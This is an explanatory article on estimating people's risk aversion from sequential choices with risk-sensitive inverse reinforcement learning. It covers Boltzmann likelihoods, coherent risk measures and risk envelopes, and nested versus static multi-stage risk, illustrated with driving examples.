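# Estimating risk aversion from sequential behaviour by maximum likelihood, and how the estimates compare with risk-neutral inverse reinforcement learning

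## Inferring what people want from what they do, and why risk matters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses statistical methods to infer the cost or reward function behind a person's observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator, the person being observed, cares only about the average cost. Risk-sensitive IRL drops that assumption and also estimates how the demonstrator weighs uncertain costs. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version based on coherent risk measures, a class of rules from finance and operations research that turn an uncertain cost into one number. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric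 Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended it to people who plan through several random events in a row, and estimated the costs and the attitude to risk together by maximum likelihood.

People usually infer a reward because nobody knows how to write it down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and trace inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. An inferred reward can carry over to roads and situations that the recordings do not contain, which is its advantage over copying the recorded actions directly.

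### Decisions in sequence

IRL describes the demonstrator as someone who acts repeatedly in a world that also changes by chance. At step $k$ the world is in a state $x_k$, for instance the positions and speeds of two cars. The demonstrator chooses an action $u_k$, such as pressing the brake. Then comes a disturbance $w_k$, a random event that the demonstrator does not control, such as the car ahead braking. The three together determine the next state:

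$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Every step has a cost $C(x_k, u_k)$, and the demonstrator's concern is the accumulated cost over some horizon $N$, which Majumdar and colleagues write as

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{N} C(x_k, u_k).$$

Because the disturbances are random, $Z$ is random even when the demonstrator follows a fixed policy, a rule for what to do in each state.

A one-step example with two possible disturbances is enough to show the difficulty with risk. A driver follows a car that brakes with probability 0.1. Staying close carries a penalty of 20 if the car ahead brakes and no penalty if it drives on. Hanging back carries a penalty of 3 either way.

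| | Car ahead drives on (0.9) | Car ahead brakes (0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Hang back | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On average, staying close is the cheaper choice. Yet this driver, facing the same situation ten times, hangs back eight times.

### From noisy choices to a likelihood

The driver's inconsistency is the easier of the two things to explain. Someone who always minimised cost would make the same choice all ten times, because one option has a lower cost than the other. A model of such a person gives any other choice zero probability, so a single lapse would rule out every cost function under which that choice was not optimal. IRL therefore needs a model of behaviour that gives lapses some probability.

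The most common one is the Boltzmann choice model, also called softmax or multinomial logit. If $c(a)$ is the cost that the person assigns to option $a$, the model gives that option the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\beta c(b)}}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the lower-cost option. At $\beta = 0$ all options are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of the lowest-cost option approaches 1. With $\beta = 1$ and two options whose costs differ by 1, the odds in favour of the lower-cost one are $e$ to 1, so the person picks it about 73 percent of the time.

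Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately, and they interpret the noise differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always takes the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. If the hidden parts follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices look random in exactly the Boltzmann proportions. Much of IRL instead treats the person as choosing randomly among the options, which leads to the same predictions.

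Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form from the assumption that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. Let $\psi(d)$ be that ratio for a difference $d$. With three options, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, so $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$. If better options also get higher probability, only an exponential function satisfies this equation. Pitis offers the argument as a guide to how an artificial agent might reasonably choose, and it is not evidence that people choose this way. The assumption also fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a driver finds staying close and hanging back equally good, and we split hanging back into two options,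 30 metres and 31 metres. The model now predicts hanging back two times in three instead of one in two, although nothing of interest has changed.

Doubling every cost and halving $\beta$ in the formula leaves every probability unchanged, so the scale of the costs and the inverse temperature cannot both be estimated from choices alone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of fixing the temperature at 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

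A model that assigns probabilities to choices can compete with other models on the same data. The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the choices that the observer actually saw. For choices $a_1, \dots, a_T$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ it is the product

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for whatever is unknown: the costs, $\beta$, or the attitude to risk. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the $\theta$ that makes this product largest. In practice people maximise its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

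For the driver, a model that predicts hanging back with probability 0.8 gives the ten observed choices, in their order, a likelihood of $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, or about 0.0067. A model that gives each option probability 0.5 yields $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00098. Both likelihoods are small because any particular sequence is improbable, so we compare the models by the ratio, which is about 7 to 1. If the driver had hung back 80 times out of 100, the ratio would be more than 200 million to 1.

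### Risk and ambiguity

The direction of the driver's choices is harder to explain. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected cost alone and would mostly stay close. A risk-averse person will accept a higher average cost to reduce exposure to bad outcomes, and a risk-seeking person will accept one for the chance of a good outcome.

Expected utility theory, the classical account in economics, represents attitudes to risk by assuming that a person minimises the average of some increasing function of the total cost, called the disutility. If the function is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral. If it steepens as costs rise, the person is risk-averse, because large costs count more than in proportion to their size. If the driver's disutility were the square of the cost, staying close would have an average disutility of $0.1 \times 20^2 = 40$ and hanging back $3^2 = 9$, so the driver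 would hang back. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024), which uses rewards and utilities instead of costs and disutilities, proves that the shape of the function makes no difference when nothing is random, because the plan with the best total stays the best under any increasing function. An observer therefore learns nothing about a demonstrator's attitude to risk from situations without randomness.

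The calculation for the driver assumed that the probability of 0.1 was known, but a driver on a real road isn't given it. Decision theorists use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probabilities. The standard illustration, which both source papers use, is a pair of urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Urn 1 contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn 2 also contains 100 balls, red and black, in unknown proportion. People offered 10 dollars for drawing a red ball overwhelmingly choose Urn 1, and they still choose it when the 10 dollars is for a black ball instead.

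No disutility curve can account for this pair of choices. Let $q$ be the share of balls in Urn 2 that a person believes are red. The only outcomes are 10 dollars or nothing, so the better urn is the one with the higher chance of winning, however the person values money. Choosing Urn 1 for red therefore implies $q < 0.5$, but choosing it for black implies $1 - q < 0.5$, or $q > 0.5$, which is a contradiction. The usual interpretation is that people dislike not knowing the odds, in addition to any dislike of losing.

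Singh and colleagues assume that the demonstrator knows which disturbances can happen but not how likely each one is. A driver who hangs back may fear a crash, or may doubt that the car ahead brakes only one time in ten. An observer cannot tell which from ten choices in a single situation. Coherent risk measures can represent both explanations because they take the highest average cost over a set of probability distributions.

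### Why IRL usually works with averages

IRL inherited risk neutrality from reinforcement learning, whose standard objective is an expected sum of rewards. That objective is very convenient. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so costs already incurred drop out of every later decision and the best action depends only on the present state. An algorithm can then compute the lowest expected cost from each state onwards, $V(x)$, from the same quantity one step later, through the Bellman equation:

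$$V(x) = \min_u \left( C(x,u) + \mathbb{E}[V(x')] \right),$$

with $x'$ as the random next state. IRL has to solve this problem again and again, once for every candidate cost function it tries, so a cheap solution matters a great deal. If the demonstrator instead minimises a curved function of the total, past costs can affect the best action and the calculation grows.

Assuming risk neutrality can also be defended on principle. The costs in IRL can include anything the person cares about, so a person who hates crashes can be given a high crash cost. Lazzati and Metelli object that the inferred reward then has to represent both the task and the person's attitude to risk, which makes it harder to interpret and to use in new situations.

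### Predicting a cautious driver

Put the expected costs of 2 and 3 into the Boltzmann formula, and the risk-neutral model predicts that the driver hangs back with probability

$$P(\text{hang back}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta}}.$$

This probability is never more than one half. At $\beta = 1$ it is 0.27, and the ten observed choices have a likelihood of about 0.000015. Lowering $\beta$ improves the fit, which is best at $\beta = 0$, where each choice is a coin toss. The model therefore fits a cautious and fairly consistent driver best by treating the driver's choices as random. If one value of $\beta$ is used for all of the driver's choices, the model also predicts a coin toss on an empty road, where hanging back has a disadvantage and no benefit.

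*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in people. Thirty online participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light meant a 500-dollar ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the light turned red 95 percent of the time, stopping was cheaper on average, most participants stopped, and the risk-neutral Boltzmann model fitted their choices well. When it turned red only 5 percent of the time, accelerating was cheaper on average, but most participants still stopped, which the model could not reproduce. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because participants took the better option 93 percent of the time in trials where the two options' average costs were far apart.

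The same researchers then had a robot arm act on such predictions. A person and the robot stacked cups together into one of two towers: a stable one worth 20 points, or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80 percent of the time and so earned 21 points on average. The risk-neutral model predicted that people would choose the unstable tower. They built the stable one in 75 percent of trials, and the robot kept reaching for the cup that its partner wanted. With a model that allowed for risk aversion, the pairs finished faster and the arm travelled less far. Only ten people took part, and the towers' averages differed by a single point, so the study shows how the error arises more than how large its effects are in general. Kwon and colleagues expect risk to matter most where the averages are close.

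In both of these studies the costs were known. When the analyst has to infer them as well, the risk-neutral model can fit cautious choices by overestimating costs, which can lead to wrong predictions in other situations. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that the driver hangs back 80 percent of the time only if the expected cost of staying close is about 4.4 instead of 2. Raising the cost of the car ahead braking from 20 to 44 produces this value, and the model then fits all ten choices as well as any model can. But suppose that the car ahead is certain to brake, and the driver can either stay close or swerve at a cost of 30. Staying close is the better choice at its true cost of 20, but the model favours swerving because it puts the cost of staying close at 44.

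Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, looked for this kind of distortion in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions with uncertain outcomes. Some judged by averages, while others overweighted rare events and losses, as people tend to. A learner that assumed users judged by averages did best with the first group. With the second group, its choices in new scenes stayed worse than those of a learner that estimated the users' attitude to risk along with the reward, and this second learner kept improving with more data. Because the simulated users were built to follow the second learner's model, the result doesn't show how often the problem arises with real people. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows mathematically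 that, more generally, even a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

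## Describing an unknown attitude to risk as a set of probabilities

An observer can explain the driver's caution without changing any costs, by assuming that the driver gives braking more weight than its probability of 0.1. Staying close when the car ahead brakes still costs 20, but a weight of 0.22 raises the assessed cost of staying close to about 4.4, the value that fits the ten choices. When the car ahead is certain to brake, braking has a weight of 1. Staying close then costs 20, and the model correctly ranks it above swerving, which costs 30.

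Coherent risk measures generalise this idea. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) introduced them for financial risks in *Coherent Measures of Risk* as rules that satisfy four axioms.

### The four axioms

A risk measure $\rho$ turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a number $\rho(Z)$. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, interpret this number as a deposit. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner set aside money for the costs that the robot may cause. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the highest possible cost. The agency's rule is coherent if it obeys these axioms:

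- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + a) = \rho(Z) + a$ for any fixed amount $a$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$.

Monotonicity means that a robot that costs less than another in both sunshine and rain never needs a larger deposit. Translation invariance means that a guaranteed fee of 5 adds 5 to the deposit. Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity as a change of units, since the deposit in cents should be 100 times the deposit in dollars. Subadditivity means that diversification never increases the total deposit. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

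Some popular rules break these axioms. For example, engineers often add a multiple of the variance to the expected cost, which violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone show this with two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. Depending on the disturbance, the first controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but its costs vary more. Expected cost plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot using this rule would pick the second.

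Value-at-risk, long the standard in banking, is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability no more than $\alpha$. It violates subadditivity. Suppose two drivers each have a 4 percent chance of a crash that costs 100, and they never crash on the same day. At the 5 percent level, each driver's value-at-risk is 0, but the pair's is 100 because the chance that one of them crashes is 8 percent. Value-at-risk also does not reflect how bad the worst cases are. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, it ranks an option with a 20 percent chance of costing 10 billion above one that never costs more than 3, because the first costs 0.01 less in a more ordinary case.

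Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity suits some tasks. A humanoid robot may have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from a target. It can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what diversifying between them would mean. For high-level decisions, they defend all four axioms and add two more, which narrow the class to distortion risk measures.

### Conditional value-at-risk

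The best-known coherent risk measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At level $\alpha$ it is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, or equivalently the average of the value-at-risk over all levels up to $\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_\tau(Z)\, d\tau.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR includes every case and equals the expected cost. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, it approaches the cost of the worst case. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

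Take the driver at $\alpha = 0.5$. If the driver stays close, the worst half of cases consists of all the cases in which the car ahead brakes, with probability 0.1, and enough of the others to make up the remaining 0.4. The average cost in that half is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 0}{0.5} = 4.$$

Hanging back costs 3 either way, so a driver with this attitude hangs back. The preference changes at $\alpha = 2/3$, where the CVaR of staying close is also 3. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann model predicts that the driver hangs back 73 percent of the time if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the observed 80 percent if $\alpha$ is about 0.46.

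### The worst average over a set of distributions

CVaR is one rule among many, and an observer has no reason to assume that a particular driver follows it. Artzner and colleagues proved a representation theorem that covers the whole class. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it has the form

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in P} \mathbb{E}_q[Z],$$

where $P$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the disturbances. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members.) This set is the risk envelope. The person assesses each option by its expected cost under whichever distribution in $P$ makes that option look worst.

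Every rule of this form is coherent. If one option costs less than another whatever happens, it has a lower average under every distribution, and so a lower maximum. Adding a constant or changing the units affects every average in the same way, and so the maximum too. The distribution that is worst for the sum of two costs may not be the worst for either cost alone, so the maximums for the separate costs add up to at least the maximum for the sum, which is subadditivity. The converse, that every coherent measure has an envelope, is harder to prove. It is more useful for IRL because it reduces the search for an unknown attitude to risk to a search for a set of distributions.

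Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, give the envelope of CVaR as the set of all distributions that assign no event more than $1/\alpha$ times its actual probability. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the driver's weight on braking, $q(\text{brake})$, can therefore be as high as $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and $0.2 \times 20$ is again 4. The envelope can range from the actual distribution $p$ alone, for a risk-neutral person, to the whole simplex (the set of all distributions over the disturbances), for a person who looks only at the worst case.

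| Risk envelope | Range of $q(\text{brake})$ | Assessed cost of staying close | Assessed cost of hanging back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $p$ (risk-neutral) | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Whole simplex (worst case) | 0 to 1 | 20 | 3 |

With two disturbances, the envelope is an interval; with three, it is a region inside a triangle; and with four, a solid inside a tetrahedron. Singh and colleagues assume that the envelope is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, so a finite list of inequalities describes it. An envelope can represent someone who overweights braking but is relaxed about lane changes, which CVaR can't do because its single number $\alpha$ applies to all events alike. However, an envelope leaves more to estimate.

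If the envelope stands for doubt about the probabilities, it explains the choices between Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a person thinks the share of red balls in Urn 2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case is a 0.4 chance of winning, whichever colour they bet on. Urn 1 gives a known chance of 0.5, so it is the better choice for either colour. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived a model of this form from axioms about preferences. The central axiom is that people like to hedge against unknown odds. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on red and black in Urn 2 has a 0.5 chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

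### Why not expected utility?

Singh and colleagues cite two other findings against expected utility. The economist Maurice Allais described the first in 1953. In his example, a lottery has 100 tickets. The safe option pays 1 million dollars on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, 5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and 1 million on the rest. Many people prefer the safe option. But if tickets 12 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the risky one. Expected utility doesn't allow the switch, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options in each version and so can't affect which option is better.

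A coherent risk measure can produce this pattern. Let the cost be the shortfall from 5 million, in millions, and let $\rho$ be half the expected cost plus half the highest possible cost, so that a lower $\rho$ is better. In the first choice, $\rho$ is 4 for the safe option and 4.31 for the risky one. In the second, it is 4.95 for the safe option and 4.75 for the risky one, so the preference reverses. CVaR on the same costs doesn't produce the reversal at any $\alpha$, which is a reason to prefer the wider class of coherent risk measures.

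The other finding is Rabin's theorem about the size of the stakes, which he explains informally in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000). For money, a steepening disutility means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11 at any level of wealth. The next 11 dollars must then be worth no more than the last 10, so the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was each time wealth rises by 21 dollars. After 42 such steps, when the person is 882 dollars richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 2 percent of what it was at the start.

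Added together, the shrinking steps make all possible gains worth at most $21 \times 11 = 231$ dollars at the current value of a dollar. Losses hurt more per dollar as they grow, and a loss of 168 dollars already outweighs that sum. The person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing 168 dollars or gaining any amount, however large, which is absurd. A sharper calculation by Rabin shows the same for a loss of 100 dollars. Singh and colleagues conclude that a curve steep enough to explain caution about moderate costs implies unrealistic caution about large ones.

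This conclusion does not apply to coherent risk measures, because they change the weights of outcomes, not the value of money. If a person gives losing a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the small bet has an assessed cost of $0.55 \times 10 - 0.45 \times 11 = 0.55$ dollars, and the person rejects it. The same person accepts an even chance of losing 100 dollars if the possible gain exceeds about 122 dollars.

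Rabin's starting assumption is realistic, since even rich people refuse small bets. According to the web page *anomalies in expected utility theory*, 71 percent of private banking clients in one group, with a median wealth above 10 million dollars, turned one down. But distorted weights don't seem to be the reason. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) measured how each participant weighted probabilities, then offered a version of the bet with the odds adjusted to cancel that weighting. They concluded that the refusals came from loss aversion, as Rabin had suspected, and not from probability weighting or the curvature of utility. Loss aversion means that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Coherent risk measures can't represent a reference point because, by translation invariance, adding the same amount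 to every outcome of every option never changes a choice.

The theorem is also less applicable to driving than to money, because it assumes a person who would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. A model that starts counting costs afresh in each traffic situation does not make that assumption, so a curved disutility of those costs need not lead to absurd predictions. Ellsberg's urns are the better argument here, because drivers rarely know the probabilities they face.

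### Attitudes that coherent risk measures leave out

Under positive homogeneity, a person has the same attitude to risk at every scale. If we divide all the driver's costs by ten, the CVaR of staying close is 0.4 and hanging back costs 0.3, so the driver still hangs back. A real driver might fear a crash but not care much about a scratch. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom on the grounds that multiplying the costs only changes the units, but a scratch is a smaller loss in the same units. Föllmer and Weber consider the axiom questionable in finance too, where it implies that an acceptable investment remains acceptable at any multiple of its size.

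They concentrate instead on convex risk measures, which still reward diversification but need not be homogeneous. These have the form

$$\rho(Z) = \max_q \left( \mathbb{E}_q[Z] - \kappa(q) \right),$$

where the penalty $\kappa(q)$ is larger for distributions that the person finds less plausible. When little is at stake, a pessimistic distribution adds less to the expected cost than its penalty takes away, and the person is almost risk-neutral. At higher stakes the pessimistic distributions take over. One example is the entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma Z}]$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and the original costs, staying close scores 4.9 against 3 for hanging back, so the driver hangs back. With all costs divided by ten, it scores 0.22 against 0.3, and the driver stays close.

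Coherent risk measures also have trouble representing people who enjoy risk. Föllmer and Weber consider coherent measures that depend only on how likely each cost is, not on which event causes it. Apart from the expected cost itself, every such measure assigns an uncertain cost a value above its average. None of them can represent a person who accepts a worse average for the chance of a good outcome.

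Singh and colleagues' envelopes can treat events differently and don't have to contain the actual distribution, which allows a limited kind of optimism. If a driver's weight on braking lies between 0 and 0.05, the driver assesses the cost of staying close at 1, half its true average. The opposite gamble costs 20 if the car ahead drives on and nothing if it brakes. Its average cost is 18, but the same driver assesses it at 20. This driver expects little braking but doesn't favour uncertainty for its own sake.

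### Learning the envelope from exact choices

Majumdar and colleagues devised a way to estimate the envelope without choosing a formula for the risk measure in advance. The method assumes that the demonstrator always makes the best choice, whereas the Boltzmann model allows for lapses. Under this assumption, each choice rules out some of the distributions in the simplex.

To see how, let the driver choose any gap $u$ from 0 to 10. If the car ahead drives on, the cost is $u^2$, because a large gap means falling behind. If it brakes, the cost is $(10 - u)^2$. The driver's envelope allows weights on braking between 0 and 0.2, but the observer doesn't know this. For gaps below 5, braking is the worse event, so the driver plans with a weight of 0.2 and minimises

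$$0.8\,u^2 + 0.2\,(10 - u)^2.$$

The best gap is 2, with an assessed cost of 16. The observer sees only the gap.

The observer works backwards from the driver's choice of gap, $u = 2$. A small change in either direction brings no improvement, so the envelope must contain a distribution under which the expected cost is flat at $u = 2$. The slope there is $4(1 - q) - 16q$, which is zero only if $q(\text{brake}) = 0.2$, and the expected cost under that distribution is 16. The driver's assessment is the highest expected cost over the whole envelope, so no distribution in the envelope can give more than 16. The expected cost at this gap is $4 + 60q$, so $q(\text{brake}) \le 0.2$, and the observer can infer the exact upper end of the envelope from a single choice.

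The observer learns nothing from it about the lower end of the range, which is the driver's lowest weight on braking. That weight affects the driver's choices only when driving on is the worse event, so the observer would have to watch such a situation to learn it.

With more disturbances, many distributions usually pass the flatness test, and the observer can't tell which of them the driver used. The method takes the one with the highest expected cost. Let $g(x,u)$ be the list of costs of action $u$ in state $x$, one for each disturbance, and let $\Delta$ be the simplex. For an observed choice $u^*$ in state $x^*$, the method solves

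$$\tau' = \max_{v \in \Delta} \; g(x^*, u^*)^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_u\, g(x^*, u^*)^\top v = 0.$$

The constraint comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints. If the driver is already braking as hard as the car allows, the slope need not be zero, but it must have the right sign, and extra variables account for this. The problem is linear in $v$, so it is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

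The distribution that the driver used is among the candidates, so $\tau'$ is at least as high as the driver's assessed cost. Every distribution in the envelope therefore satisfies $g(x^*, u^*)^\top v \le \tau'$. This inequality defines a half-space, and the method discards the part of the simplex outside it. The method starts with the whole simplex and makes one cut for each observed choice. Later linear programs can search only what remains, which makes their cuts tighter.

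The remaining set always contains the true envelope. Before any data are available, the method treats the demonstrator as considering only the worst case, and it relaxes that assumption only as far as the demonstrator's choices require.

### When the predictions converge

Singh and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many observed choices, the estimated envelope correctly predicts the demonstrator's action in every state of some region. The choices must be optimal, and the states in which they are made must come arbitrarily close to every state in the region. The costs must change continuously with the state and be strictly convex in the action, which means that under each disturbance they curve upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. A technical condition also keeps the set of low-cost actions bounded.

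In outline, the proof first shows that the set remaining after each cut predicts the choice that produced the cut. The distribution from the linear program stays in the set after the cut, and the observed action is the best response to it. Strict convexity guarantees that no other action does equally well. The correct predictions extend to the whole region because the sets shrink towards a limit, the best action varies continuously with the state and the set, and the observed states come close to every other state.

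The theorem guarantees that the method predicts the right actions, even though it may not recover the right envelope. In the gap example, if braking is the worse event in every situation, the method never learns the lower end of the interval, but its predictions don't depend on it.

Strict convexity is a strong assumption for driving. A driver who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has two good actions with a terrible one between them, which a convex cost function can't represent. Singh and colleagues leave the non-convex case open. Their cuts remain valid there, because an optimal action must still satisfy the KKT conditions, but the predictions may not converge.

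The method was tested on a simulated linear-quadratic system, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the costs are quadratic. The state had ten dimensions and the action five. Each of the three disturbances had its own randomly generated dynamics, and the true envelope was also randomly generated. After about 20 observed states, the estimated envelope closely matched the true one. The prediction error on 30 separate test choices had already fallen sharply after 10 observed states. This is fast, but the simulated demonstrator always chose exactly as the model assumes.

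### Unknown costs

So far the observer has known the costs. If they are unknown, Singh and colleagues write them as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the car ahead and the jerkiness of the ride. The weights $c(h)$ are non-negative. Because of positive homogeneity, their scale doesn't affect the best choice, so they can be set to sum to 1. The optimality conditions now multiply two unknowns, the probability $v(j)$ of disturbance $j$ and the weight $c(h)$ of feature $h$, and a linear program can't contain such products.

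The solution is to treat each product as a single unknown, $z_{jh} = v(j)\,c(h)$. The conditions are linear in these new variables, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The method can then cut down the set of possible tables $z$ just as it cut down the simplex. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for driving on and 0.2 for braking, and the weights are 0.7 for distance and 0.3 for comfort:

| | Distance | Comfort | Sum |
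|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Brakes | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The row sums return the probabilities and the column sums return the weights.

The linear program also admits tables that cannot be written as products. For example, a table with 0.5 for comfort if the car drives on, 0.5 for distance if it brakes, and zeros elsewhere would describe a driver whose priorities depend on what the other car does. No single set of weights produces this table. Excluding such tables would require a non-convex constraint, and the problem would no longer be a linear program. Singh and colleagues suggest checking the result instead. If the corners of the remaining set all give similar weights, and their tables are close to true products, the separation into costs and attitude to risk is probably good. In a version of the linear-quadratic test with three unknown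 weights and 200 observed choices, the estimates clustered tightly around the true values.

The separation isn't necessary for prediction alone, because the table contains everything the method needs to compute the next action. The separation matters when only one part changes, for example when the same cautious person takes on a new task.

### Lapses, changes of mind and unseen plans

People are less consistent than these simulated demonstrators, and the method cannot undo a cut. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a person who is risk-averse at first and becomes risk-neutral halfway through the observations. The method still classifies the person as risk-averse, because the earlier cuts have removed the distributions that would explain the later choices.

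A single lapse can do similar damage in the other direction. If the driver in the gap example once lets the gap shrink to 0.5, the same calculation gives $q(\text{brake}) \le 0.05$, and a hundred later choices of a gap of 2 cannot raise this bound. Those later choices require a weight of 0.2, so if the linear program searches only the remaining set, it has no solution for them. More data makes this problem worse because each observation is another chance for a lapse.

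Planning over time creates a different problem. A driver preparing for what the car ahead might do has a plan for each possibility, and the quality of all these plans affects how the driver prepares. But the observer sees only the plan for the event that happened, so if the car ahead accelerates, the observer doesn't see how the driver would have responded to braking.

With only one random event, Majumdar and colleagues could fill in the missing plans. Nothing uncertain remains after the event, so the attitude to risk does not affect the response. Ordinary IRL can therefore estimate the costs from the responses that occurred, and an optimiser can compute the best response to each event that did not occur. The linear program then works as before.

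This no longer works when the driver looks several events ahead. The best response to an event that didn't happen now depends on how the driver would have weighed the events after it, and therefore on the unknown envelope. With four possible events at each of two stages, there are 16 sequences, and the observer sees only one. The optimality conditions multiply unknown probabilities by unknown plans, and the resulting non-convex problem is intractable. Singh and colleagues therefore gave up the guaranteed outer bound and the convergence theorem for this case. They fix the directions of a limited number of half-spaces in advance and use maximum likelihood to estimate how far each one cuts into the simplex. A lapse then makes an envelope less likely but doesn't rule it out.

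## How a risk-averse person plans over several steps

A risk envelope describes how a person assesses one uncertain event. When several events follow each other, the person could apply it once to the total cost or separately at each stage. A risk-neutral person gets the same answer both ways because expected costs add up. Most risk-averse people get different answers, so an observer has to decide which method the demonstrator uses before estimating their risk aversion.

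### Assessing the total or assessing each stage

Suppose a driver goes through two independent stages. In each one, the car ahead brakes with probability 0.1, and the driver incurs a loss of 20 if it does. The driver evaluates risk using CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$.

A static risk measure applies once, to the total. The total is 40 with probability 0.01, 20 with probability 0.18, and otherwise 0. The worst tenth of cases therefore contains all the 40s and half of the 20s, and its average is

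$$\frac{0.01 \times 40 + 0.09 \times 20}{0.1} = 22.$$

A nested risk measure works backwards from the last stage. If $Z_0$ is the cost now and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the costs of the two stages, the assessed cost is

$$Z_0 + \rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2)\big),$$

where $\rho_1$ is the assessment that the driver will make after the first stage. Braking fills the whole worst tenth of the second stage, so $\rho_1(Z_2)$ is 20 whatever happened before. Seen from the start, the driver faces 20 if the car ahead drives on in the first stage and 40 if it brakes. The worst tenth of these cases is again all braking, and with $Z_0 = 0$ the result is 40.

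| Stages | Expected cost | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 57 | 200 |

With ten stages, the nested driver prepares for braking at every stage, which happens once in ten billion drives. The two versions agree at $\alpha = 1$ and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, but between those extremes the same $\alpha$ can describe very different people. A driver who assesses the total of two stages would need an $\alpha$ of 0.01 to reach the 40 that the nested driver reaches at 0.1.

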